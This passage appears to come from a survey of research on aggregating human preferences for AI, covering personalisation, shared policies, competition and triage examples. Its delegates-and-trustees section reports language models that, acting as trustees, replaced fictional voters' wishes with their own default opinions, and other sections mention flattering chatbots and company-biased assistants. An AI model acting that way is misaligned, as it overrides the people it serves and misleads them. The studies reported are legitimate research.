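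Choices in a driving simulator give a partial contrast. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, had people drive a virtual car and choose between two lanes with different obstacles. One condition involved sacrificing themselves. Participants generally spared as many virtual people as they could. But they were in no real danger and weren't choosing a car to own, so the result doesn't show that buyers would give up their own protection.

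Chatbot users rate replies meant for them, so they are like a car buyer choosing for themselves. A doctor who sorts other people's cases is more like a policymaker choosing for everyone. A hospital that combined the two kinds of data would be training its assistant on answers to different questions, and the comparisons alone wouldn't show which question each person was answering.

### How well one person stands in for another

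Even when everyone answers the same question about their own life, one person's answer predicts another's rather weakly. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed about 2,900 Americans pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. Each story covered a fictional person's work, income, relationships and death. The researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death, and weighted the answers to match the US adult population. They also gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and told it only that it was an adult American.

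The table shows how often different predictors match one person's answer. The figure for another person's answer without noise follows from the study's estimates. The other figures are taken directly from the study or are its correlations converted into percentages.

| Predictor | Match with a person's answer |
|---|---|
| Another person's answer | 61% |
| Another person's answer, without noise | 66% |
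| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 68% |
| What the majority truly prefers | 71% |
| The same person's answer four weeks later | 74% |

People often give different answers when they compare the same pair of lives twice. Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that each person has a fixed preference but answers at random some of the time. If a share ν of answers is random, the correlation between a person's two answers to the same pair is (1 − ν)². The observed correlation was 0.49, so ν is about 0.30. After correcting for random answers, they estimate that on an average pair 80 per cent of people prefer one life and 20 per cent prefer the other. GPT-5.4 sided with the majority on an estimated 86 per cent of pairs when it answered directly and 92 per cent when it reasoned first, though both estimates have wide margins of error.

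GPT-5.4 predicts other people's answers better than a single person does largely because it is more consistent. A person whose answers contained no noise would do about as well as the model does when it answers directly. A hospital that copies one doctor's single answer to each case therefore also copies that doctor's occasional mistakes. Under the researchers' assumptions, a majority vote of five people would predict another person's answer about as well as GPT-5.4 answering directly, and a vote of nine would match GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

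Besides the noise, people's true preferences also differ. The study's estimates imply that two people's true preferences agree on about 72 per cent of pairs. In the normal illustration from the theory section, this corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.64. At that correlation, choosing by one person's preferences captures roughly 80 per cent of the attainable average benefit. That falls within the range calculated earlier for kidneys, chatbots, food and trolley problems.

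The model approximated a typical American, but the researchers couldn't get it to approximate a particular one well. They added each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children to the prompt, then their answers to eight questions about attitudes such as willingness to take risks. GPT-5.4 changed many of its choices, but their correlation with the respondents' choices rose only from 0.33 to 0.36 when it answered directly, and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 when it reasoned first. The kidney exemplars likewise changed a model's answers without reliably bringing them closer to the person's.

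A model can also predict choices well and still get the trade-offs wrong. GPT-5.4 matched more of people's choices with reasoning than when it answered directly, but its answers with reasoning put the value of a longer life, measured in income, at more than double the human value. Its direct answers overstated that value by 44 per cent, a gap that could be due to chance. A health service that used the model to decide how much to spend on extending lives could get the amount badly wrong.

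The study also leaves questions of fairness open, because no respondent's choice took anything away from anyone else. Knowing what suits each person doesn't settle who should go without, as with the chatbot that sent ten patients to a doctor with time for four. Cooper and colleagues' results suggest that the same respondents might have chosen more cautiously if asked to choose for a country.

### What people ask of AI

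The life-story respondents chose between options that researchers had written. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyses what people asked for in their own words, using answers from the 1,500 participants in the PRISM survey, who were from 75 countries. The survey asked them to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave, and to describe in two to five sentences the traits it should always show and the behaviour they didn't want to see.

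Truthfulness was the most common request, from 49 per cent of participants, and nobody asked for less of it. Friendliness and support came next with 23 per cent, while 12 per cent mentioned equality or social justice. The average answer was only about 40 words long, and many people may want things they didn't think to mention, so these low figures don't show that people disagree.

People directly disagreed about some traits. Of the 15 per cent who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57 per cent wanted it to and 33 per cent didn't, with the rest unclear or in between. Of the 11 per cent who mentioned safety restrictions, 65 per cent were in favour and 23 per cent were against. Some people asked for protection from harmful content, while others called such restrictions censorship.

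People who ask for the same thing may also mean different things by it. Some participants who wanted truth asked for every side of an issue so that they could decide for themselves. Others wanted the consensus of experts, and a few wanted facts that are unpopular or "politically incorrect". An answer that satisfies the second group could annoy the third, but a tick-box survey would have recorded all three as wanting truth. Categorising the answers also involves judgement. When a second researcher independently coded a tenth of them, the two researchers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49.

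The question didn't specify whether participants should speak for themselves or for everyone, and they did both. One wanted responses that fit their own religious views. Others wanted AI to protect humanity or to treat all cultures with respect. Many attached conditions, such as no abusive language unless the user asks for it, which would let people get different responses without changing the default for everyone else. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that the paired comparisons used in RLHF give annotators no way to separate what they like from what they think is good for the public. A developer could at least ask for both, for example by having each annotator mark the answer they would want for themselves and the one they would want for everyone.

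### Who agrees with the models in Europe

Differences in what people want matter more if models consistently reflect the views of the same people. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the answers of ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The questions, on values and opinions, came from the 2023–24 European Social Survey. The researchers asked each model every question 20 times and used its most common answer.

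For a question with R possible answers, they scored the agreement between a person and a model as

1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / R

and averaged over the questions that all ten models had answered. The models' overall scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75. The scale flatters cautious answers. On a question answered from 0 to 10, a model that always says 5 can never score below 0.55, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest score, did tend to choose the middle. Comparisons between groups are more informative than the overall scores, and the researchers found that people's tendency to give extreme answers didn't explain the main patterns.

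The models agreed more with people who were better off, better educated or less religious. The largest gaps were:

| Groups compared | Gap in score | Equivalent on a 0–10 question |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 | 1.0 point |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 | 0.6 points |
| Most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 | 0.4 points |

A gap of half a point is small for a single answer, but this gap is an average over dozens of questions and is mostly in the same direction across models. If a hospital replaced one of these models with another, the same groups would probably still be further from the model's answers. Part of the religious gap may come from questions about gay rights and gender equality, which most models either answer in favor of equal rights or refuse to answer.

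Differences between countries hardly shrank when the researchers reweighted each country to have the same mix of age, education, income and other characteristics. The same model may therefore fit a poor Swede and a poor Bulgarian quite differently. Country and 15 personal characteristics together explained between 28 and 43 per cent of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model. Much of the rest may be noise in the survey answers, but some of it reflects people whose views are unusual for their country, class and religion. Selecting annotators by those characteristics wouldn't reliably include such people.

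Who seemed well represented again depended on the kind of question. In twenty-one of the questions, respondents read a description of someone's personal values and say how much that person is like them. Most of the others are about society, such as whether the government should reduce differences in income. For six of the ten models, country explained much less of the variation on the personal questions than on the full set. Wightman and colleagues note that people with identical abstract values can hold opposite opinions on practical matters. A model could match two neighbours equally well on how much they value fairness, but match only one of them on whether the government should raise taxes.

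## Personalised answers or one rule for everyone

Two neighbours who disagree about taxes can each use a chatbot that shares their view, but they will still live under the same tax law. Similarly, developers can let a model's behaviour vary with each user's preferences, which is *personalisation*, or apply one decision rule to everyone affected, which is a *shared policy*. People can have their own way about only some things, so much of the argument is about which things those are.

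### The case for personalising

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a model trained on pooled feedback serves an "average user" who matches no real person well. She sometimes describes this user as a compromise. If half of all users want 50-word answers and half want 500, a model that settles on 275 suits nobody. At other times she describes the average user as the majority. If 60 per cent of users want direct answers and 40 per cent want caveats, a model that learns to be direct fails the 40 per cent. Ordinary RLHF is closer to the second case, since it can magnify a small majority.

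The mismatch grows with the number of traits. Suppose users split 60 to 40 on three independent traits, such as length, formality and technical detail. Only 22 per cent are in the majority on all three. With ten such traits, only 0.6 per cent are in the majority on all of them, so a model that always follows the majority goes against nearly every user's preference on at least one trait. How much this matters depends on the trait, because a slightly formal tone is a smaller problem than an explanation the user can't follow.

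Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, because users with unusual preferences gain and nobody else loses. She cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent over models without personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks. A Pareto improvement is plausible when personalisation changes the length of an answer, but it can't happen with the hospital's single queue.

She also responds to the objection that a model for every user would cost too much. She says developers can add a small set of adjustable weights for each user to one shared model, and that one existing system serves thousands of these sets from a single graphics processor. Another objection is that preferences are too unstable to learn. She replies that some, such as a person's expertise, change slowly, and that a system can treat others, such as urgency, as temporary.

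The objection about manipulation is harder to dismiss. A model that knows someone's values and weak points could persuade that person more effectively, or gradually shift their preferences towards whatever is profitable. Gârbacea replies that a single model manipulates people too, by making them more alike. She cites research in which prolonged use of language models increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions by nearly 70 per cent. This is a real drawback of uniform models, but it doesn't answer the objection. A uniform influence can't target one person's weaknesses, and outsiders can detect it more easily because everyone receives it.

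Gârbacea's main safeguard is *bounded personalisation*. Style, tone, length and technical level can adapt freely. Value-laden topics and vulnerable users require extra protection, including a way for users to see, correct and delete what the system has learned about them. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that could harm third parties stay the same for everyone. A trained model may still produce answers outside these limits. The personalised reward models described earlier became worse at safety even though their users had only asked for a different style. Gârbacea suggests testing specifically whether personalisation creates ways to harm third parties.

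### The case for a shared policy

A model's answers can harm people who never use it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that developers mostly optimise for each user's satisfaction and check for effects on everyone else afterwards, if at all. They cite an experiment in which models that flattered their users made them less willing to act in other people's interest. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with their sister may be pleased to hear that the sister is in the wrong, but the sister doesn't get to rate the answer.

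Fairness also requires treating like cases alike. Suppose each doctor in the hospital has a triage assistant fitted to their own judgement. Of two patients with the same symptoms, age and history, one could then wait ten minutes and the other four hours, depending only on which doctor was on duty. Doctors already differ in this way, so the assistants would preserve an existing unfairness. But the hospital could remove it by giving every doctor the same assistant.

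A shared rule also makes it easier to hold someone accountable. A patient who waited four hours can ask what the rule was, and a regulator can test it on thousands of invented cases. If each doctor has a separate model, the regulator has to test every model, and test it again whenever it adapts. Gârbacea considers personalisation and shared standards compatible, because a system can adapt its style while keeping common commitments to accuracy and safety. This works for how an assistant explains a patient's place in the queue, but the place itself must either depend on the doctor's preferences or follow the shared rule.

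A shared policy raises the question of who writes it. In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) argue that current methods impose a narrow group's values on a huge range of users and give a few companies control over which views their models spread. Consulting the public doesn't necessarily change this. Peter and Devlin describe a project in which about 1,000 Americans helped to write principles for Anthropic's models. The company later adopted only one principle from the public vote, although it acknowledged that the public's list overlapped little with its own.

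Peter and Devlin want communities to shape alignment for particular uses, and they contrast a chatbot that advises voters with a character in a video game. They object to one policy for the whole world, but their argument allows a policy shared by the people a decision affects. For example, a town could set the rule for its own hospital without asking anyone else to adopt it.

### Who bears the consequences

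The arguments on both sides imply that the user's preferences should decide choices whose consequences fall on the user, and that a shared rule should decide choices whose consequences fall on other people, who should have a say in that rule. Gârbacea's boundaries are already based on a distinction between effects that are mainly internal to the user and effects on others.

A writing assistant leaves most choices to the user. The user decides whether a letter is blunt or polite and whether it runs to one page or three, and a model that learns the user's taste saves them from repeating the same instructions. If the letter accuses a neighbour of theft, the user can still choose the tone, but the assistant shouldn't invent evidence to suit a preference for vivid accusations.

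A patient's choice between two treatments for their own illness is also largely personal, despite the higher stakes. One patient may accept a dangerous operation for the chance of a longer life, while another prefers fewer years with less pain. A model helping a patient choose should weigh the options by that patient's values, not the average patient's or the doctor's, but it should quote the same survival rates to everyone. Some treatments also affect other people. Unnecessary antibiotics encourage resistant bacteria, and an organ given to one patient isn't available to another, so patients aren't entitled to decide who receives an organ, even though they can decide whether they want a transplant.

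When an assistant applies a triage rule, its user is a doctor, who bears almost none of the consequences, so even a model that matches the doctor's preferences perfectly may not serve the patients. The patients bear the consequences, but their interests conflict, so no single patient's preferences can settle the order either. The hospital can let doctors choose the length and language of their notes, but the order of the queue should come from a rule that the hospital has adopted openly and that patients can challenge.

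The test doesn't determine which shared rule to adopt, so the hospital still has to choose between, say, the highest average benefit and the best result for the worst-off. Effects that seem limited to one user can also add up. One person who reads only agreeable news summaries does little harm to anyone else, but Anderson and colleagues worry that millions of people with personalised summaries would no longer share a common set of facts. Before treating a setting as personal, a developer should ask what would happen if everyone used it.

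Developers' published guidelines set the limits of personalisation somewhat differently. OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in late 2025, ranks instructions by authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the root-level rules, businesses that build on the models can adjust many other behaviours, and users can adjust what remains, including most matters of style. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a similar structure. It contains a short list of hard constraints that no instruction can lift, lets businesses change default behaviours within Anthropic's limits, and lets users make further changes within the limits set by the business. It also gives users a few protections that businesses can't remove.

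Both documents set fixed limits on serious harm, and under both, models should consider people outside the conversation. But the right to customise a model depends mainly on who is giving the instructions. In the triage case, the hospital is the business and the doctor is the user, while the patients have no place in the ranking. They can influence the rule only if the hospital gives them a way to do so.

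### Personal and mandatory settings in cars

Philosophers had a similar dispute about self-driving cars before chatbots became common. One side favoured a *personal ethics setting*, which lets each owner decide whom the car should protect when a crash is unavoidable. Jason Millar argued that owners, like patients, have the right to make decisions about their own lives, and that engineers shouldn't make those decisions for them. In 2017 Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued for a *mandatory ethics setting*, the same for every car, because personal settings would probably lead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if they had all cooperated.

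The town of drivers in the previous section was in this position. An invented version with two people, Ana and Bob, shows why a mandatory setting helps. Both drive and walk. The table gives each person's yearly risk of death, in deaths per million, with Ana's first.

| | Bob's car protects Bob | Bob's car minimises deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's car protects Ana | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |
| Ana's car minimises deaths | 7, 1 | 2, 2 |

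Ana lowers her risk by 1 if her own car protects her, whatever Bob's car does. The same is true for Bob, so both end up with a risk of 6 when they could have had 2. If Ana alone chose the generous setting, her risk would rise to 7. A mandatory setting solves the problem by binding both of them, so even self-interested people have reason to vote for it.

The argument depends on people sharing the risks fairly evenly. Someone who drives everywhere gives up protection as a passenger and gains nothing as a pedestrian, so the rule isn't in that person's interest. A law could also lead to more deaths if it put people off buying safer cars, as the surveys in the previous section suggested it might. And the example assumes that the mandatory setting minimises deaths, but a government might choose a worse one.

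Hospital waiting lists could develop the same problem. A patient would gain by using a personal assistant that described their symptoms as persuasively as possible. If every patient used one, nobody would move up the list, and the hospital would be less able to tell who was seriously ill.

### When competition helps

Users of personalised models might also worry about the interests of the companies behind them. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) give the example of a drug manufacturer that provides a medical assistant and has a reason to make it recommend the company's own products. They find that personalisation can help users get good advice when such companies compete.

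In their mathematical model, each company first commits to how its AI will converse. Each user then picks the most useful AI, talks to it and makes a decision. In the *personalised game*, a company can commit to a different way of conversing with each user. In the *anonymous game*, its AI has to converse with all users in the same way, as with an AI model that anyone can download.

The main result requires *weak market alignment*. Each company's payoff must split into separate parts, one for each user, and each user's benefit must be roughly a weighted sum of the companies' parts for that user, with no negative weights. Suppose a patient's health benefit from some advice is u. Company A receives u plus a bonus s when the patient buys its drug, and its rival B receives u minus s. Neither company's payoff exactly matches the patient's benefit, but the average of the two does, because the s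 terms cancel out.

Suppose the patient is getting bad advice from A, and good advice would raise u by 6 but reduce A's bonus by 8. A would lose 2 by improving its advice, but B would gain 14 by winning the patient over with better advice. The two changes always add up to twice the patient's gain, so at least one company gains by offering better advice, and bad advice can't last. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, where no company can gain by changing course alone, each user does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned AI that has only the information all the companies share.

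This reasoning fails in the anonymous game. If B improves its advice to one patient, it has to improve it for everyone, so it may gain 14 on the first patient but lose 20 on a second, and would then rather keep quiet. The researchers construct a case in which weak market alignment holds but the companies' AIs provide essentially no useful information. Their guarantee of good results without personalisation assumes, among other things, *strong market alignment*, in which each company's payoff is roughly a weighted sum of the users' benefits, again with no negative weights. If someone with unusual preferences joins the market, existing users keep their guarantee in the personalised game but can lose it in the anonymous one.

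To test the conditions, the researchers used OpinionQA, a set of questions from American opinion surveys. They treated demographic groups as users and language models as companies. Weighted combinations of the models matched the groups well, and adding models improved the match, though some groups remained harder to match than others. Strong market alignment was harder to satisfy, with errors about 40 per cent larger.

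The test shows that different models' opinions can be combined to approximate a group's, but not that companies' commercial interests can be combined in the same way, as the theorem requires. If every company profits from keeping people talking for longer, no positive weighting of their interests removes that bias. Wightman and colleagues also found that ten models tended to agree more with the same kinds of Europeans, which suggests that different models' errors may not cancel out.

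In the theorem, each user's benefit depends only on that user's own decision, so it doesn't cover effects on third parties. It therefore supports personalisation where a decision affects only the user. When a hospital uses a triage assistant, the decisions also affect patients on the waiting list, who can't switch to a competing assistant. Competition for the hospital's business would reward companies for pleasing the hospital.

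### People who are unsure what they want

The competition result assumes that users know what is good for them and choose accordingly. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, drop that assumption and reach a less favourable conclusion. They study an algorithm that shortlists options for a person, who then picks one but sometimes misjudges their own true preferences.

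In their example, Alice prefers route 1 to route 2 and route 2 to route 3, but one time in ten she mistakes route 2 for the best. A perfectly aligned algorithm that shows her its top two routes offers 1 and 2, so she still chooses wrongly one time in ten. An algorithm that ranks route 3 above route 2 offers 1 and 3, and she always picks route 1. The second algorithm's ranking differs from hers, but it serves her better because it removes the option that confuses her. The researchers conclude that personalising "may end up being harmful" when people are unsure of their own preferences.

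However, misalignment helps Alice only because her favourite route is still on the list. If an algorithm wrongly demotes the best option, she always does worse. Disagreement also tends to hurt people who are very unsure, and it hurts when the misplaced options are nearly as good as the best one. The evidence consists of proofs and simulations. Showing Alice her favourite beside an option she will easily reject also takes some personalisation, because the designer has to know her favourite. So the result is a better argument against copying someone's whole ranking than against learning about them.

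When everybody gets the same shortlist, the one with the highest average benefit can leave a minority worse off than if they had chosen without help. This can happen if 99 per cent of people have one set of preferences and 1 per cent have the opposite. Song and colleagues show that adding a little randomness to the shortlist can sometimes make everyone better off than they would be without help. When a new option appears at random, people who love it can take it and the rest can usually ignore it.

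People may also act against their own interests while a system is learning from them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, a mathematical study from 2025, considers users whose clicks don't always reflect what they want. Such a user can steer the algorithm only by thinking far enough ahead, for instance by skipping something tempting today to avoid more of it tomorrow. Otherwise, the algorithm steers the user towards its own objective. The study suggests adding a small button that does nothing useful but takes effort to press, so that users can signal disapproval without leaving. In a design like this, the people who find it hardest to plan ahead benefit least from personalisation.

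Anderson and colleagues propose a different remedy, an optional mode that aims at a person's long-term well-being. Users would choose between an assistant that carries out requests, one that thinks problems through with them and one that challenges them. Days or weeks later, users would be asked about regret or progress. The researchers accept that this risks paternalism and would require the assistant to explain its objections briefly and let the user overrule it. An optional mode doesn't protect people harmed by someone else's flattering chatbot, since the user who most needs to be challenged may never switch it on.

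### Delegates and trustees

If an assistant acts for someone who may be mistaken, its developer has to decide whether it should follow that person's stated wishes or serve their interests. Political theorists have long asked the same about elected representatives. A *delegate* votes as the constituents would, while a *trustee* uses their own judgement about what is best. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, cite Edmund Burke, who told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgement and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. They contrast Burke with James Madison, who described representative government as delegation to a small number of elected citizens and warned that enlightened statesmen won't always be in charge.

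The researchers had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters, then asked four models from 2024 and 2025 to vote for them on policies. As delegates, the models predicted each voter's choice. As trustees, they estimated how well off the voter would be after a yes or a no. In one version they gave a score u for each of six five-year periods, and the researchers combined the scores as

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅

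and chose the option with the higher total. When α is 1, all six periods count equally. When α is 0.5, the last period counts for only about 3 per cent as much as the first.

With a long-term weighting, the trustees moved closer to expert opinion on questions where experts largely agree. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100. But on contested questions, the votes moved towards the default answer each model gave when it wasn't representing anyone. GPT-4o's agreement with its default answer rose from 63 to 83 per cent. Average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent.

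The move towards expert opinion may not reflect better judgement, because the models' default positions on those questions matched the experts'. A trustee that substituted its own opinion would have produced much the same result. The voters were also fictional, so nobody could say whether a vote had served their interests.

Republican and lower-income voters lost more of their say than Democrats and high earners when the models acted as trustees rather than delegates. On contested policies, the switch from delegate to trustee raised agreement with the models' defaults from 19 to 62 per cent for Republicans and lowered it from 92 to 86 per cent for Democrats. Agreement rose from 54 to 76 per cent among voters earning less than $50,000, and from 73 to 78 per cent among those earning over $100,000. A trustee assistant would therefore override the people who disagree with it most, while those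 who already agree with it would see little sign of its bias.

The consequences test helps separate the personal part of a decision from the shared part. A vote is one person's contribution to a decision that binds everyone, so a faithful delegate seems right for casting it, while the rule for counting votes is shared. Triage could work the same way. An assistant could help each resident express their view on how the hospital should set priorities, and the hospital could then apply the resulting rule equally to all residents.

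### What models do with norms and policies

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) tested how language models respond when a user's preference conflicts with a social norm. Their benchmark, PACT, describes situations such as dinner at a home in India, where the norm is to wait for the host but the guest would rather start while the food is hot. The model must recommend either following the norm or allowing the preference. The researchers varied who preferred what, along with the people's countries, ages and genders.

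The models differed widely. Mistral-7B nearly always followed the norm, whereas Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5.4-mini allowed the preference most often. In some cases both guest and host preferred to ignore the norm. Ignoring it then passes the consequences test, since neither minds, and most models became more permissive, but Mistral-7B still followed the norm. Further training to follow instructions had made Llama more permissive and Mistral less so, which suggests developers are changing the balance between norm and preference, perhaps without intending to.

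Country affected the models' answers more than age or gender did. The models allowed preferences more readily in Western and Latin American settings than in most Asian and Middle Eastern ones. Borah and colleagues warn that this pattern could reflect stereotypes in the training data rather than real differences between countries. They also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about 63 situations. People disagreed most about situations set in their own country, so an assistant that enforces a single local norm may be favouring one side of a disagreement within that country.

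The models were poor at recognising which situations divide people. The correlation between variation in a model's answers and variation in people's answers was 0.24 at best. Most of the main models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o wrote the preferences, so the results are weak evidence of how the largest models would treat a real user's request. The forced choice also excluded compromises, such as asking the host whether to start.

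Organisations need a model to follow their policy even when it differs from the model's usual behaviour. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested this with 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. Weller and Barkett estimated how heavily the court weighed 45 features of a case, such as delays or access to a lawyer, and did the same for ten models. They calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights, which is 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they tend to oppose each other. If a court weighed delay three times as heavily as the lack of a lawyer and a model did the reverse, their similarity on those two features would be 0.6.

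The models' similarity to the court ranged from −0.21 to 0.84, and neither price nor general ability predicted how similar a model was. When the researchers described the court's weights in the prompt, eight of the ten models moved closer to the court, three of them by a statistically significant amount. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from −0.06 to about 0.63. A written policy changed some models' decisions considerably, unlike most of the exemplars in the prompting section.

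The same method largely failed on old German decisions about consumer credit. None of the five models scored above 0.21, and all were close to guessing at matching the recorded decisions. After reading the bank's weights, the models relied more on legitimate signs of risk. For example, the average share of weight they gave to the applicant's current account rose from 0.18 to 0.35. But they didn't adopt the bank's reliance on sex and marital status, and four of the five gave less weight than before to whether the applicant was a foreign worker.

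This could be a welcome refusal to discriminate. But part of the fall may be arithmetic, because the measure is a share of the total, so more weight on one feature leaves less for the others. Weller and Barkett add that the models may be unable to adopt an arbitrary policy, or may be bad at judging credit. The cause matters to a hospital because a model that rejects only unfair rules is safer than one that obeys everything, but a model that can't follow the hospital's rule is no use for applying it.

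The reasons a hospital's assistant gives to patients wouldn't reliably show whether it applies the agreed rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 57 per cent of the credit cases, but in its actual decisions that status had a 0.15 share of the weight before the model was given the bank's policy and 0.03 afterwards. To check its assistant, the hospital would have to estimate the weights from the assistant's decisions, as the researchers did.
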